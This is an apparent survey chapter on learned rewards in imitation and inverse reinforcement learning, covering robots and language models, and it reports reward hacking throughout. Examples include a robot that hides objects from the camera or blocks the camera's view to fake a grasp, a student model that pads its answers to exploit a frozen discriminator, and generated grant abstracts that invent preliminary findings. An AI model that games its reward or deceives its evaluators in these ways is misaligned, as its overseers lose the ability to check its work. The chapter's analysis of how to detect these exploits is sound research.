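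The robot had no control over the starting positions or the light, so it couldn't exploit these cues, and the reward just stopped being informative. An agent that can influence a cue may pursue it. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the policy can then settle in states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour. In Xu and Denil's stacking task, for example, the agent hid the objects from the camera.

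### Frozen and moving rewards

An error that the policy finds in a frozen reward stays there. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller language model, the student, to imitate answers from GPT-5-Chat. A discriminator learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the student's, and its score was the student's reward. They compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept training.

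With the frozen discriminator, the student began to write excessively long answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) after about 300 training steps. The researchers saw no such drift over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training. The student's overlong answers became new negative examples, so they no longer earned a high reward. This is direct evidence that continued training of the discriminator can remove an exploit. But the researchers were testing their own method, and length is the only symptom they describe, so a subtler exploit could have escaped them.

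Continuing to train the discriminator causes problems of its own. It produces false negatives once the agent succeeds, as in AGILE, and it keeps changing the agent's target. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends on which of the student's answers serve as negatives. The discriminator can also stop detecting the policy's earlier mistakes, as GAIL's did, and the policy could then return to them.

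Keeping old negatives doesn't always fix the problem. Luo and colleagues also trained a version of GAIL's discriminator on everything the policy had ever done. The discriminator's agreement with the true reward about which policy updates were improvements rose from 26% to 65% on Ant but fell from 63% to 33% on HalfCheetah.

A reward that is updated during training can also lag behind the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that updating the discriminator only once per policy update leaves the reward noisy and open to exploitation. Its method updates the discriminator several times per policy update, reuses old examples and limits the size of the rewards.

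Some robotics researchers still prefer a frozen classifier. *PAKT* gives a reward only when the classifier's output is above 0.85. A high threshold excludes states with uncertain scores, but it doesn't exclude failures that the classifier mistakenly scores above the threshold.

### Making errors harder to exploit

*Regularisation*, which discourages a network from fitting fine detail, is the usual defence against memorising. Żołna and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, cropping and rotation of the images, and found that this was necessary but not sufficient. A discriminator has to locate the red block to reward lifting it, so it can also locate the blue and green ones. If an irrelevant cue is easier to detect than the relevant one, strong regularisation may make the problem worse.

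TRAIL uses the first ten frames of each episode, before either the person or the robot has done anything useful. When the discriminator can distinguish the person's early frames from the robot's, training pushes it to ignore the difference. TRAIL matched or beat the human demonstrators on all the main tasks, including the one with extra blocks. The method requires someone to know that the early frames contain nothing relevant to the task, and the discriminator could still use a cue that appears only later, such as a shadow during the lift.

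Another approach limits the discriminator's inputs. Żołna and colleagues tried a small discriminator on top of a fixed, randomly initialised vision network, which made irrelevant cues harder to pick up. This discriminator worked fairly well with the extra blocks but still overfitted. Luo and colleagues removed information about the environment's physics from the inputs. They found that removing too little did not fix the problem, while removing too much discarded useful information.

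In the drawer task, the researchers redrew each camera image so that every object the instruction didn't name appeared in its original position. An attempt on the wrong drawer then looked like no progress. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. But this method requires a way to redraw the scene and an instruction that names everything that matters. If a robot knocked over a vase on the way to the drawer, the reward wouldn't penalize it, because the redrawn image would show the vase in its original position.

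*Ensembles* average the outputs of several discriminators, so an error in one has less effect on the reward. Averaging helped Luo and colleagues because discriminators from different stages of training made different mistakes. It would help much less if they all made the same mistake, such as using daylight to identify expert data.

Restricting the policy instead of the reward isn't guaranteed to prevent reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites a theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues showing that reward hacking remains possible if the restricted set contains some policy and all its slight variations.

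### Asking about the highest scores

A person can correct a false positive directly, but can't label every state. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed the user the state that the classifier had scored highest since the last question and asked whether it was a success. The policy is already trying to reach such states, so a false positive there does the most harm. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, a more common choice, worked less well.

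They tested this on a real robot arm, starting from 80 images of success per task. Training took one and a half to four hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task (questions asked) | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster (25) | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box (50) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
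| Put a book on a shelf (75) | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled at most 0.4% of the states in each run. Ten trials is a small sample, but the combined method also performed best or tied for best on three simulated tasks with five training runs each.

In the method that uses only questions, a "no" adds a negative example and removes a false positive. VICE already treats everything the robot does as negative, so when questions are added to it, a "no" changes nothing and only a "yes" adds an example. The questions in VICE mainly make up for the small number of success images. In both methods, the robot never asks about a good state with a low score, so if the classifier wrongly rejects some correct results, the error may never be discovered.

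People's answers can also be wrong because their view is limited. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a robot through a single camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Asking more questions about the same camera images would have reinforced the mistake, but a second camera could have exposed it.

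## How can the reward be checked without a true one?

A rising learned reward can mean that the policy has improved or that it has found a flaw in the reward, and nothing in the training procedure distinguishes the two. For example, a robot that hides its empty hand from the camera earns as much reward as one that has grasped the object. With GAIL, even a steady reward is ambiguous, because a discriminator that has learned nothing gives the same flat reward as an ideal discriminator does when the policy imitates the expert perfectly. Engineers therefore need evidence from outside the training loop to check the reward.

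### Judging the outcomes

The most direct check is to have people judge what the agent produced. In AGILE's arrangement task, a human accepted 58% of 200 final states. If we treat the episodes as one random sample, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/200), or 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 65%. To narrow that interval to two points either way, someone would have to judge about 2,300 episodes, which would take about six and a half hours at ten seconds each.

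The interval accounts only for chance variation in which episodes were sampled. Suppose the judge accepts one in ten wrong arrangements but never rejects a right one. If it gives a score of 58%, the true success rate is 53%, and judging more episodes would not reveal the error. A second judge might reveal it, unless both judges accept the same wrong arrangements.

At each level, Bahdanau and colleagues kept the run with the highest learned reward out of ten, and only then judged its episodes. The choice therefore didn't inflate the score, and the interval is fair for the policies they kept. But the interval doesn't show how a typical run would do, or whether the run they kept was the best of the ten. Judging a few dozen episodes from every run would show whether people also rate runs with a higher learned reward more highly.

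### Human judges in the Playroom

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group used human judgement on a larger scale in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). The agents act in the Playroom, a simulated set of rooms with toys and furniture. One player, the setter, types an instruction or a question, and another, the solver, responds. The researchers recorded 610,608 episodes between pairs of people, about two years of play, with 320,144 different setter messages.

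Nobody could write a checker for all of the setter's requests. In one episode, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table, and the researchers count this as a success.

The researchers trained agents with a mixture of behavioural cloning and a form of GAIL whose discriminator receives short sequences of images and text. They evaluated the agents with several kinds of test, ranging from low to high effort. Programmed checks scored six scripted tasks, such as lifting a named object or counting objects. In other tests, people watched videos of the agents or interacted with them directly. The agents never trained on the scripted checks, but the researchers used them to choose between two training runs of each agent and to decide when to stop training. The scripted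 scores are therefore slightly inflated, and the human judgements are a more independent test.

People also attempted the scripted tasks, without being told whether they had succeeded, and scored well but not perfectly. Their judgment of when a task was finished didn't always match the programmed criterion. An agent that scores below 100% on such a check may be using a different criterion from the programmer's rather than failing the task.

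Some of the easily computed measures were misleading. Agents trained with GAIL were worse than agents trained only by behavioural cloning at predicting what people did next in held-out recordings, yet they did better on the scripted tasks. Human judgements of success agreed more closely with the scripted tasks than with the prediction scores. The discriminator's loss was also hard to interpret, because it rose as the agent became more human-like and later fell as the discriminator got better at distinguishing the agent from humans. Low discriminator scores on human recordings outside its training data were a more useful warning. Agents trained with such a discriminator tended to behave badly, though the researchers describe this evidence as anecdotal. This check needs only a few held-out demonstrations, but it can't reveal bad agent behaviour that the discriminator mistakenly scores as human.

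The researchers report that the scripted and human tests generally ranked the agents in the same order. They also trained models to predict human ratings, and the predictions agreed well with people's ratings. Such a model can help compare agents that have never trained on it, but it is itself a learned reward, so a policy that trained on it could exploit its errors.

The follow-up *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) had people judge human players as well as agents. The human results give a baseline for the agents, since judges can reject human attempts too. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) considers live interaction the closest measure of what the researchers want, but describes it as slow, expensive, and hard to control because nobody can predict what participants will ask for.

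### Scoring behaviour of known quality

People can also judge recordings once and reuse those judgments to test many rewards. A good reward should score the recordings they judged good above the ones they judged bad.

In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this test on two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into position and turning a pen with a simulated hand. Their method, LFIRL, first trains a policy to imitate the expert and then works out a reward from that policy. They used the rewards from LFIRL and eight other methods to score equal numbers of good and bad recordings, so guessing would classify 50% correctly. On the block task, the reward from Offline ML-IRL, one of the other methods, classified only 43% correctly, which is reason enough not to train a policy on it. On the pen task, Offline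 ML-IRL's reward classified 66% correctly, but with a standard deviation of 12 points over five runs.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because recordings made before training contain few examples of the failures a policy will later learn. The reward model in the drawer experiment did well on failures in general but barely better than chance on wrong-drawer failures, which training then made more common. The engineer should therefore collect new recordings from the trained policy, have people label them and repeat the test.

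### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

A stricter check is to freeze the learned reward, discard the policy trained with it and train a new one from scratch. Chen and colleagues did this in simulation, measuring how often the new policy reached the goal in mazes and how many tasks it completed in a kitchen. GAIL's ideal final discriminator would fail this check because its reward is flat. Training a new policy may also expose errors in the reward that training the first one did not.

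A new policy may fail because of how it was trained rather than because of the reward, since LC-RL's reward worked far better with an exact solver than with a trial-and-error agent. Success may not be due to the learned reward either, as the Hopper agent with a constant reward showed. An engineer can test for this second problem by training another policy on a constant reward and comparing the two, though someone still has to judge the outcomes.

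Changing the environment before retraining makes the check more informative. In the two-button building, the room reward and the button reward lead to different behaviour only after the electrician swaps the wires. An observer who then watches 20 visits can usually tell the policy that goes to room A 71% of the time from the one that goes there 29% of the time. So a well-chosen change can reduce the number of human judgements needed, but it helps only with errors the engineer thought to look for.

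### Distances between reward functions

When researchers do have a true reward, they can compare it directly with the learned one. Chen and colleagues scored the same state-action pairs with both and measured the correlation. The correlation averaged 0.77 for LFIRL, 0.66 for AIRL and 0.47 for Offline ML-IRL across six tasks.

Correlation is unaffected by differences in scale or by an added constant, but it is affected by potential shaping. In the two-button building, a reward of 0.9 for arriving in room A differs from the true room reward only by shaping, so it leads to the same behaviour under either wiring. But it is given one step earlier, and its correlation with the room reward is −0.32.

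Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to solve this problem, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. If k is the correlation between the standard forms of two rewards, the distance between the rewards is √((1 − k)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

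The table compares three rewards with the true room reward, assuming that all states and actions are equally likely and that either action leads out of a room. The plain correlations use the old wiring.

| Reward | Plain correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for arriving in room A | −0.32 | 0 |
| 0.9 for pressing button 1 | −0.32 | 0.81 |
| −1 for being in room A | −1 | 1 |

Under the old wiring, arriving in room A and pressing button 1 are the same event, so plain correlation can't separate the first two rewards. EPIC separates them because it also compares rewards on transitions the wiring rules out, such as pressing button 1 and arriving in room B. This is useful when the environment may change. Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicts how well policies trained on the learned reward perform, even in unseen environments.

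The same feature is a weakness for learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when only a few of the possible transitions are available.

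EPIC can compare two learned rewards even without a true one. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), for example, uses it within a training loss. An engineer could learn one reward from each half of the expert evidence and measure the distance between them. If the distance is large, at least one of the rewards may be wrong. Both could share a mistake, however, so a small distance is only weak evidence that they are right. If nearly all the example snakes lie in the middle of the grid, both rewards will underrate snakes in the corners.

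### Choosing settings without a reward

An engineer has to choose the method's settings, such as the learning rate, the size of the networks and when to stop training. Researchers usually pick the settings that score best on the true reward. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, point out that anyone who had this reward could train on it directly instead of imitating an expert.

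They looked for substitutes for the true reward on nine simulated tasks, five with walking or running robots and four with a five-fingered hand. They used three methods: behavioural cloning, an adversarial method from the GAIL family, and PWIL, which rewards the agent for staying close to the expert's states and actions. For each method and task, they trained agents with 100 random combinations of settings and five random seeds, more than 10,000 agents in all. They then simulated 100 engineers, each of whom tried 25 combinations, kept the policy that looked best by a substitute measure, and learned its true score only afterwards.

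The best substitute was *state divergence*, which measures how far the agent's distribution of states is from the expert's. In a 10-step episode in the corridor, the expert spends one step in cell 1, one in cell 2 and eight in cell 3. To match the expert, an agent stuck in cell 1 would have to move a tenth of its time by one cell and eight tenths by two cells, so its divergence is 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.7. When the simulated engineers used state divergence to choose both the method and its settings, their agents scored about as well as the demonstrator. Comparing the agent's actions with the expert's worked less well, much as predicting human actions did in the Playroom.

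The learned reward was a poor guide, usually worse than comparing actions. Hussenot and colleagues explain that an adversarial reward keeps changing, so totals from different runs or times may not be comparable. This casts some doubt on how Bahdanau and colleagues chose among their ten runs. AGILE's reward is 0 or 1 at each step, which removes differences in scale, but each run still had its own discriminator.

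State divergence would be little help for AGILE, because AGILE's examples show only finished states and every necessary intermediate step would count as a departure from the expert. The measure also tracks resemblance to the expert, which is the wrong target for a passenger who wants a driver more cautious than they are. The demonstrations in these experiments also came from trained programs, and the agent could observe every relevant quantity.

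Another option is to tune the method on a similar task that has a reward. The table shows the results of this for the adversarial method, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Settings chosen on | Door | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| Door | – | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
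| Ant | 0.48 | – | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| Hopper | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.83 | – | 0.06 |
| Humanoid | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.91 | – |

Settings that made the agent better than the demonstrator on Hopper made it almost useless on Humanoid. Tuning on several tasks helped, but tuning by state divergence on the target task still worked better.

### When the hidden reward did the tuning

The first row of the table also illustrates a problem with many published scores, because every agent beats the demonstrator although the method is designed only to copy. Hussenot and colleagues regard such results as an artefact of choosing policies by their true reward. On the hand tasks, all three methods scored much lower when the selection used a substitute measure instead. A benchmark can therefore greatly overstate how well a method would work on a task without a true reward if the person tuning the method can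 see that reward, even when the learner cannot.

*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) still used the task's reward to choose settings. It evaluated each combination of settings ten times during training, with ten attempts each time, and passed the highest average reward to the search program. Taking the highest of several noisy results adds a further bias. If a policy had a 50% chance of success on each attempt throughout training, the best of ten such evaluations would average about 74%. Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests cover more aspects of a reward than a single score does, but they also rely on success measures or rewards from the simulator.

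The main figures from Orsini and colleagues are likewise estimates of the performance expected from trying about 13 random combinations of settings and keeping the one with the best true score. Someone without a reward can still use their findings as starting points. For instance, discriminators with a single hidden layer did best on all ten tasks, and ordinary safeguards against overfitting often worked about as well as ones designed for adversarial training.

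Starting points taken from artificial demonstrations may be wrong for human ones, however. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, was one of the best safeguards on most tasks, but Xu and Denil's correction for unlabelled successes did better on the two tasks with human demonstrations. According to Orsini and colleagues, the pauses in human demonstrations also add difficulty, because in the same state a person usually does nothing and only occasionally makes the move that matters. There is no reason for a program trained by reinforcement learning to pause like this.

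The human demonstrators weren't trying to do quite what the programmed reward measures. In the door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but people sometimes stopped a little earlier, so an agent that copied them perfectly would lose reward. Some of the hammering demonstrations scored so low that Orsini and colleagues suspect they were failures, though they still consider the programmed reward a reasonable measure of the trained policies.

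## Do these methods work for language models and robots?

For many language model and robot tasks, people can supply good examples but nobody has written a reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives the example of highly rated answers on question-and-answer websites. Many such answers exist, but no program can check whether a new answer is equally good.

### Text as states and actions

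A language model writes one token at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment adds that token to the text. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". An expert's answer is a demonstration, and the reward is the only part of the problem that is missing.

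When a language model writes an answer, appending a token always has the same effect, so nobody can rewire the environment as in the two-button building. That removes much of the ambiguity about the reward. For a soft-optimal expert with σ = 1 and no discounting, the probability of a whole answer grows exponentially with its total reward. If experts give one answer three times as often as another, its total reward is log 3 ≈ 1.10 higher. Potential shaping can still move reward from one token to another, but that doesn't matter when the same tokens always produce the same answer. Enough expert answers to one prompt would therefore determine the total reward of every complete answer, up to a constant. In practice, a dataset often has only one answer per prompt, so the learned reward depends on how the network generalises from other prompts.

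The usual way to train on expert answers is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of each token the expert wrote. SFT is behavioural cloning for text and has the same weakness, because in use the model continues its own text rather than the expert's. SFT is also hard to apply when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as current models often do, because expert answers seldom include any reasoning. Calculating how likely the model is to give the expert's answer would mean adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many. Cai and colleagues instead learn a reward for the answer and use reinforcement learning to find reasoning that leads to a high reward.

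### A critic that compares two answers

Cai and colleagues call their method RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). It repeats four steps:

1. The language model receives a question and writes its reasoning, followed by an answer.
2. The same model, now acting as a *critic*, receives the question, the expert's answer and the model's answer, with no label on either. It reasons about them and then names one as the expert's or declares a tie.
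3. The critic earns 1 for naming the right answer and 0 for naming the wrong one. The policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0 when it doesn't. A tie earns each of them a fixed amount in between.
4. Reinforcement learning improves both. It samples 16 responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

For the mathematical tasks, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. The critic therefore maximizes its expected reward by declaring a tie unless it has more than a 55% chance of identifying the expert's answer. If it can identify the expert's answer 80% of the time, the policy receives 0.2 on average, and can raise this to 0.6 by writing answers that the critic can't reliably tell from the expert's. When the two answers are equally good, a tie gives the policy a constant reward, whereas without ties the critic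 would have to guess and the policy would receive 0 or 1 at random. As with GAIL, the reward stops changing once the policy matches the expert.

The researchers tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, for example 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. A program can check the answers in both tasks, but RARO didn't use those checks for training. The third task was to write a poem from a short description, with about 40,000 published poems as the expert evidence. The last column shows the results of reinforcement learning with the checker as the reward.

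| Task (model size) | Untrained | SFT | RARO | Trained with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (1.5 billion) | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (1.5 billion) | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath (7 billion) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the original (7 billion) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO clearly beats SFT trained on the same answers. On Countdown, the RARO model learned to try combinations, check whether they were too high or too low, and try again, which the SFT model didn't do. Allowing twice as much reasoning raised the RARO model's accuracy to 61.3%, while SFT stayed at 40.7%. But RARO takes more training steps than reinforcement learning with a checker, and on DeepMath it remained almost nine points behind.

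The two mathematical tasks are only partly like tasks without a checker. The Countdown "expert" was GPT-5, and the researchers discarded every problem it couldn't solve. In DeepMath, the expert evidence is the single correct answer, and the critic sees it next to the model's. If the two agree, the critic can declare a tie without solving the problem, much as if it had an answer key, but if they differ it still has to work out which is right. This comparison would help much less with essays, because a good essay can be nothing like the expert's.

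A further experiment tested the critic without the expert's answer. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the trained critic compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament. On DeepMath, this raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. Picking an answer at random would not have changed the accuracy, so the critic can rank answers without seeing the expert's. The model had some of this ability before training, since the untrained model's accuracy also rose under the same test settings, from 44.2% to 50.8%.

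For poems, the one task without a checker, the largest model's win rate stayed at 25.0% with the tournament, while the smallest model's rose by 0.4 points and the middle one's by 4.7. GPT-5 both wrote the descriptions and judged all the poems, so the results don't measure what human readers would prefer. Training on poems was also less stable, and the critic's and policy's rewards swung back and forth. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may favour very different answers at different points in training, which makes it hard to say what standard it has learned.

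### A judge that sees one answer

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, use a separate model as the judge and show it one answer at a time, without the reasoning that produced it. Their method, RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning), is close to GAIL. The judge outputs the probability D that an answer came from the expert evidence, and D is the reward.

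This can work even when the judge seems to be failing. Suppose a model learning multiplication gets 95% of products right. The correct product then appears in all the expert answers and 95% of the model's, so the best possible judge gives it a score of D = 1/(1 + 0.95) = 0.51. A wrong product never appears in the expert answers, so it gets D = 0. This judge identifies the source of an answer only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, but its reward separates right from wrong perfectly. Similarly, Bou and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy approached 50% as the model improved, but its scores still fell as the errors grew.

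When a question has only one correct answer, AGILE's false negatives do little harm, because D for that answer can't fall below 0.5. But a number puzzle often has several solutions, and the judge may reject a correct one because the expert chose another. The researchers suggest that this may be partly why the judge's accuracy stayed above chance in the puzzle task below.

The experiments used Qwen3 models and varied the size of the judge while using the same model to write the answers. In the second task, the model writes its solution to a number puzzle into a small program. In the third, it works out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

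| Task | SFT | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge | Trained with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 86.1% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Number puzzle in code | 44.9% | 71.8% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Molecular formula | 94.5% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

In the first two tasks, RAL with the larger judge did about as well as the checker, with differences within the margins of error, though RAL had more training steps than the methods it was compared with. In the third task, RAL beat the checker by a wide margin. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a question when all its sampled answers get the same reward, which happens often with a weak model and a pass-or-fail checker. The judge can score a nearly correct formula higher than a hopeless one. But SFT beat both RAL and the checker, so an adversarial method may not be worth using when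 a model can learn to produce the answer directly.

The judge's size mattered a great deal. A large judge may have learned some arithmetic or chemistry in its earlier training, in which case the expert answers mainly determine which of its abilities it uses. The same method could do much worse in a field that the earlier training barely covered.

Both studies used the hidden checker to decide which stage of training to report, which someone without a checker couldn't do. Cai and colleagues chose the version with the best validation score, and Bou and colleagues reported the best accuracy that any version reached on the held-out questions.

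### Scoring the reasoning as well

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, can score every token of the reasoning, not just the final answer. A discriminator trained only to separate expert text from model text could rely on the expert's style. To prevent this, R-AIRL counts the model's own reasoning as a positive example if it reaches the expert's final answer. It also corrupts some of the expert's reasoning, for example by changing a number, and uses the result as a negative example.

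In seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, at least one of R-AIRL's three versions did better than SFT. With a Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems, the best version scored 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for SFT and 89.0% for training with a checker. The version that scores every token was the least reliable, and the same model scored only 38.4% with it.

Much of the success came from comparing final answers. When the researchers dropped that comparison for a smaller model, its accuracy fell from 56% to 31%, and the correlation between the learned reward and correctness fell from 0.47 to 0.18. Each question in these datasets has one correct answer, so matching the expert's answer is practically the same as being right. The method can do without a separate checker only because the demonstrations contain the correct answers. It would need another way to distinguish good legal advice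 from bad.

Of the three methods, R-AIRL provides the best evidence that a learned reward can be reused. The researchers used a learned reward to choose among 16 answers from a model trained by SFT. They tried rewards learned with two other language models on three datasets, and all 18 combinations beat a random choice, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points. A reward learned from school mathematics also helped with medical exam questions, by 3.0 points with one model and 5.5 with the other. The rewards could also locate mistakes. When the researchers inserted an error into a correct solution, the sharpest drop in one model's token-by-token reward came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

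Using a learned reward to choose among existing answers is easier than training a policy on it, because training lets the policy search for answers that exploit the reward. None of the three studies trained a new policy from scratch on a frozen learned reward. RAL used its judge only to train the model that the judge had learned alongside.

### Grant proposals that pass as real

Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. The expert evidence was abstracts of funded grants. Biomedical researchers, all with a PhD or working towards one, saw a real abstract next to a generated one and had to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they picked the real one by mistake. Someone who couldn't tell them apart would do so half the time.

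| Source of the abstract | Researchers fooled |
|---|---|
| RAL | 55% |
| Same model before RAL | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% |

The researchers couldn't reliably recognise RAL's abstracts. The margin of error is about nine points, so some of the gain over the untrained model may be due to chance. Five language models took the same test and were harder to fool. RAL's abstracts fooled them 35% of the time on average, compared with at most 4% for the abstracts from other sources.

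This experiment asked human judges where an abstract came from, not whether it was good, so it tested D rather than A, the probability that an observer would approve. Bou and colleagues note that the later abstracts base their hypotheses on preliminary findings. The model must have invented those findings, because it was given only a title. An abstract can look exactly like a funded one even if no reviewer would approve it after learning how it was written. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

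An easier task, writing biomedical abstracts on any topic, shows that the judge needs to keep learning. When a frozen language model provided the reward, 125 of 128 abstracts ended up about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With RAL's judge, the abstracts became almost entirely biomedical and stayed varied.

### Robots and images of success

A robot's *success classifier* takes a camera image and estimates whether the task is complete. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a real robot arm eventually succeeded in every trial. It needed at most 155 human judgements per task, counting both the success images and the answers to the robot's questions. *PAKT* used about 4,500 images per task, labelled with a button, which would take seven and a half minutes to collect at ten images a second. In both studies, each new task needs new images.

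*General reward models* are meant to avoid this. Engineers train one model on recordings of many tasks, and it then scores camera images against a written instruction. Robometer, which provided the reward in the drawer experiment, is one such model. Training on its scores made both successes and attempts on the wrong drawer more common. Robometer hadn't been built for this task, and anyone watching would have rejected many of the attempts it rewarded.

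These results support learned rewards less strongly than the language-model experiments do, because none shows that a learned reward can replace human judgement on a new task.

### Learning from a person's movements

Other robots learn from recordings of people at work. Asali and Doshi (2024), in *Visual IRL for Human-Like Robotic Manipulation*, used a depth-sensing camera to film people sorting onions. Software tracked the person's arm and the position of each onion, and classified the onion as blemished or not. AIRL then learned a reward and a policy from these recordings. A separate program translated the human arm movements into joint angles for a seven-joint robot arm. A second arm, with six joints, learned to pour liquids from bottles into matching containers.

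This removes the need to label finished states, although someone still has to label images of onions to train the software that recognises them. Asali and Doshi interpret the learned reward as the person's preferences for the task. The method doesn't justify this, because their version of AIRL lets the reward depend on the action. Such a reward may be no more than the log-probability of what the expert did, as in the example of the two-button building. The robot also carries out a translated version of the policy learned from the human recordings, rather than using the reward to learn a new policy for its own body, so its performance doesn't test whether the reward would transfer.

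Asali and Doshi want robots to move like people because they expect human co-workers to find this more comfortable. Their main measures are prediction errors, the smoothness and length of the movements, and the time taken. These measures can show whether a robot moves like a person, but not whether people are comfortable working next to it. In Basu's driving study, many participants preferred a style that differed from their own.

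### A reward written as a program

Most of these rewards are neural networks, which are hard to inspect. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write the reward as a program. The method generates candidate programs and repeatedly improves them to fit the expert's demonstrations. The researchers tested it on simulated robots, the BabyAI grid world and tasks in Android phone apps, and report that the resulting rewards trained strong policies. All three settings have a true reward for comparison, and none involves a physical robot.

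Writing the reward as a readable program makes some errors much easier to find. In the two-button building, an engineer could see at once whether the program rewards pressing button 1 or being in room A. The demonstrations fit both programs equally well, so the engineer would still have to know, or ask, whether the expert cares about the button or the room.
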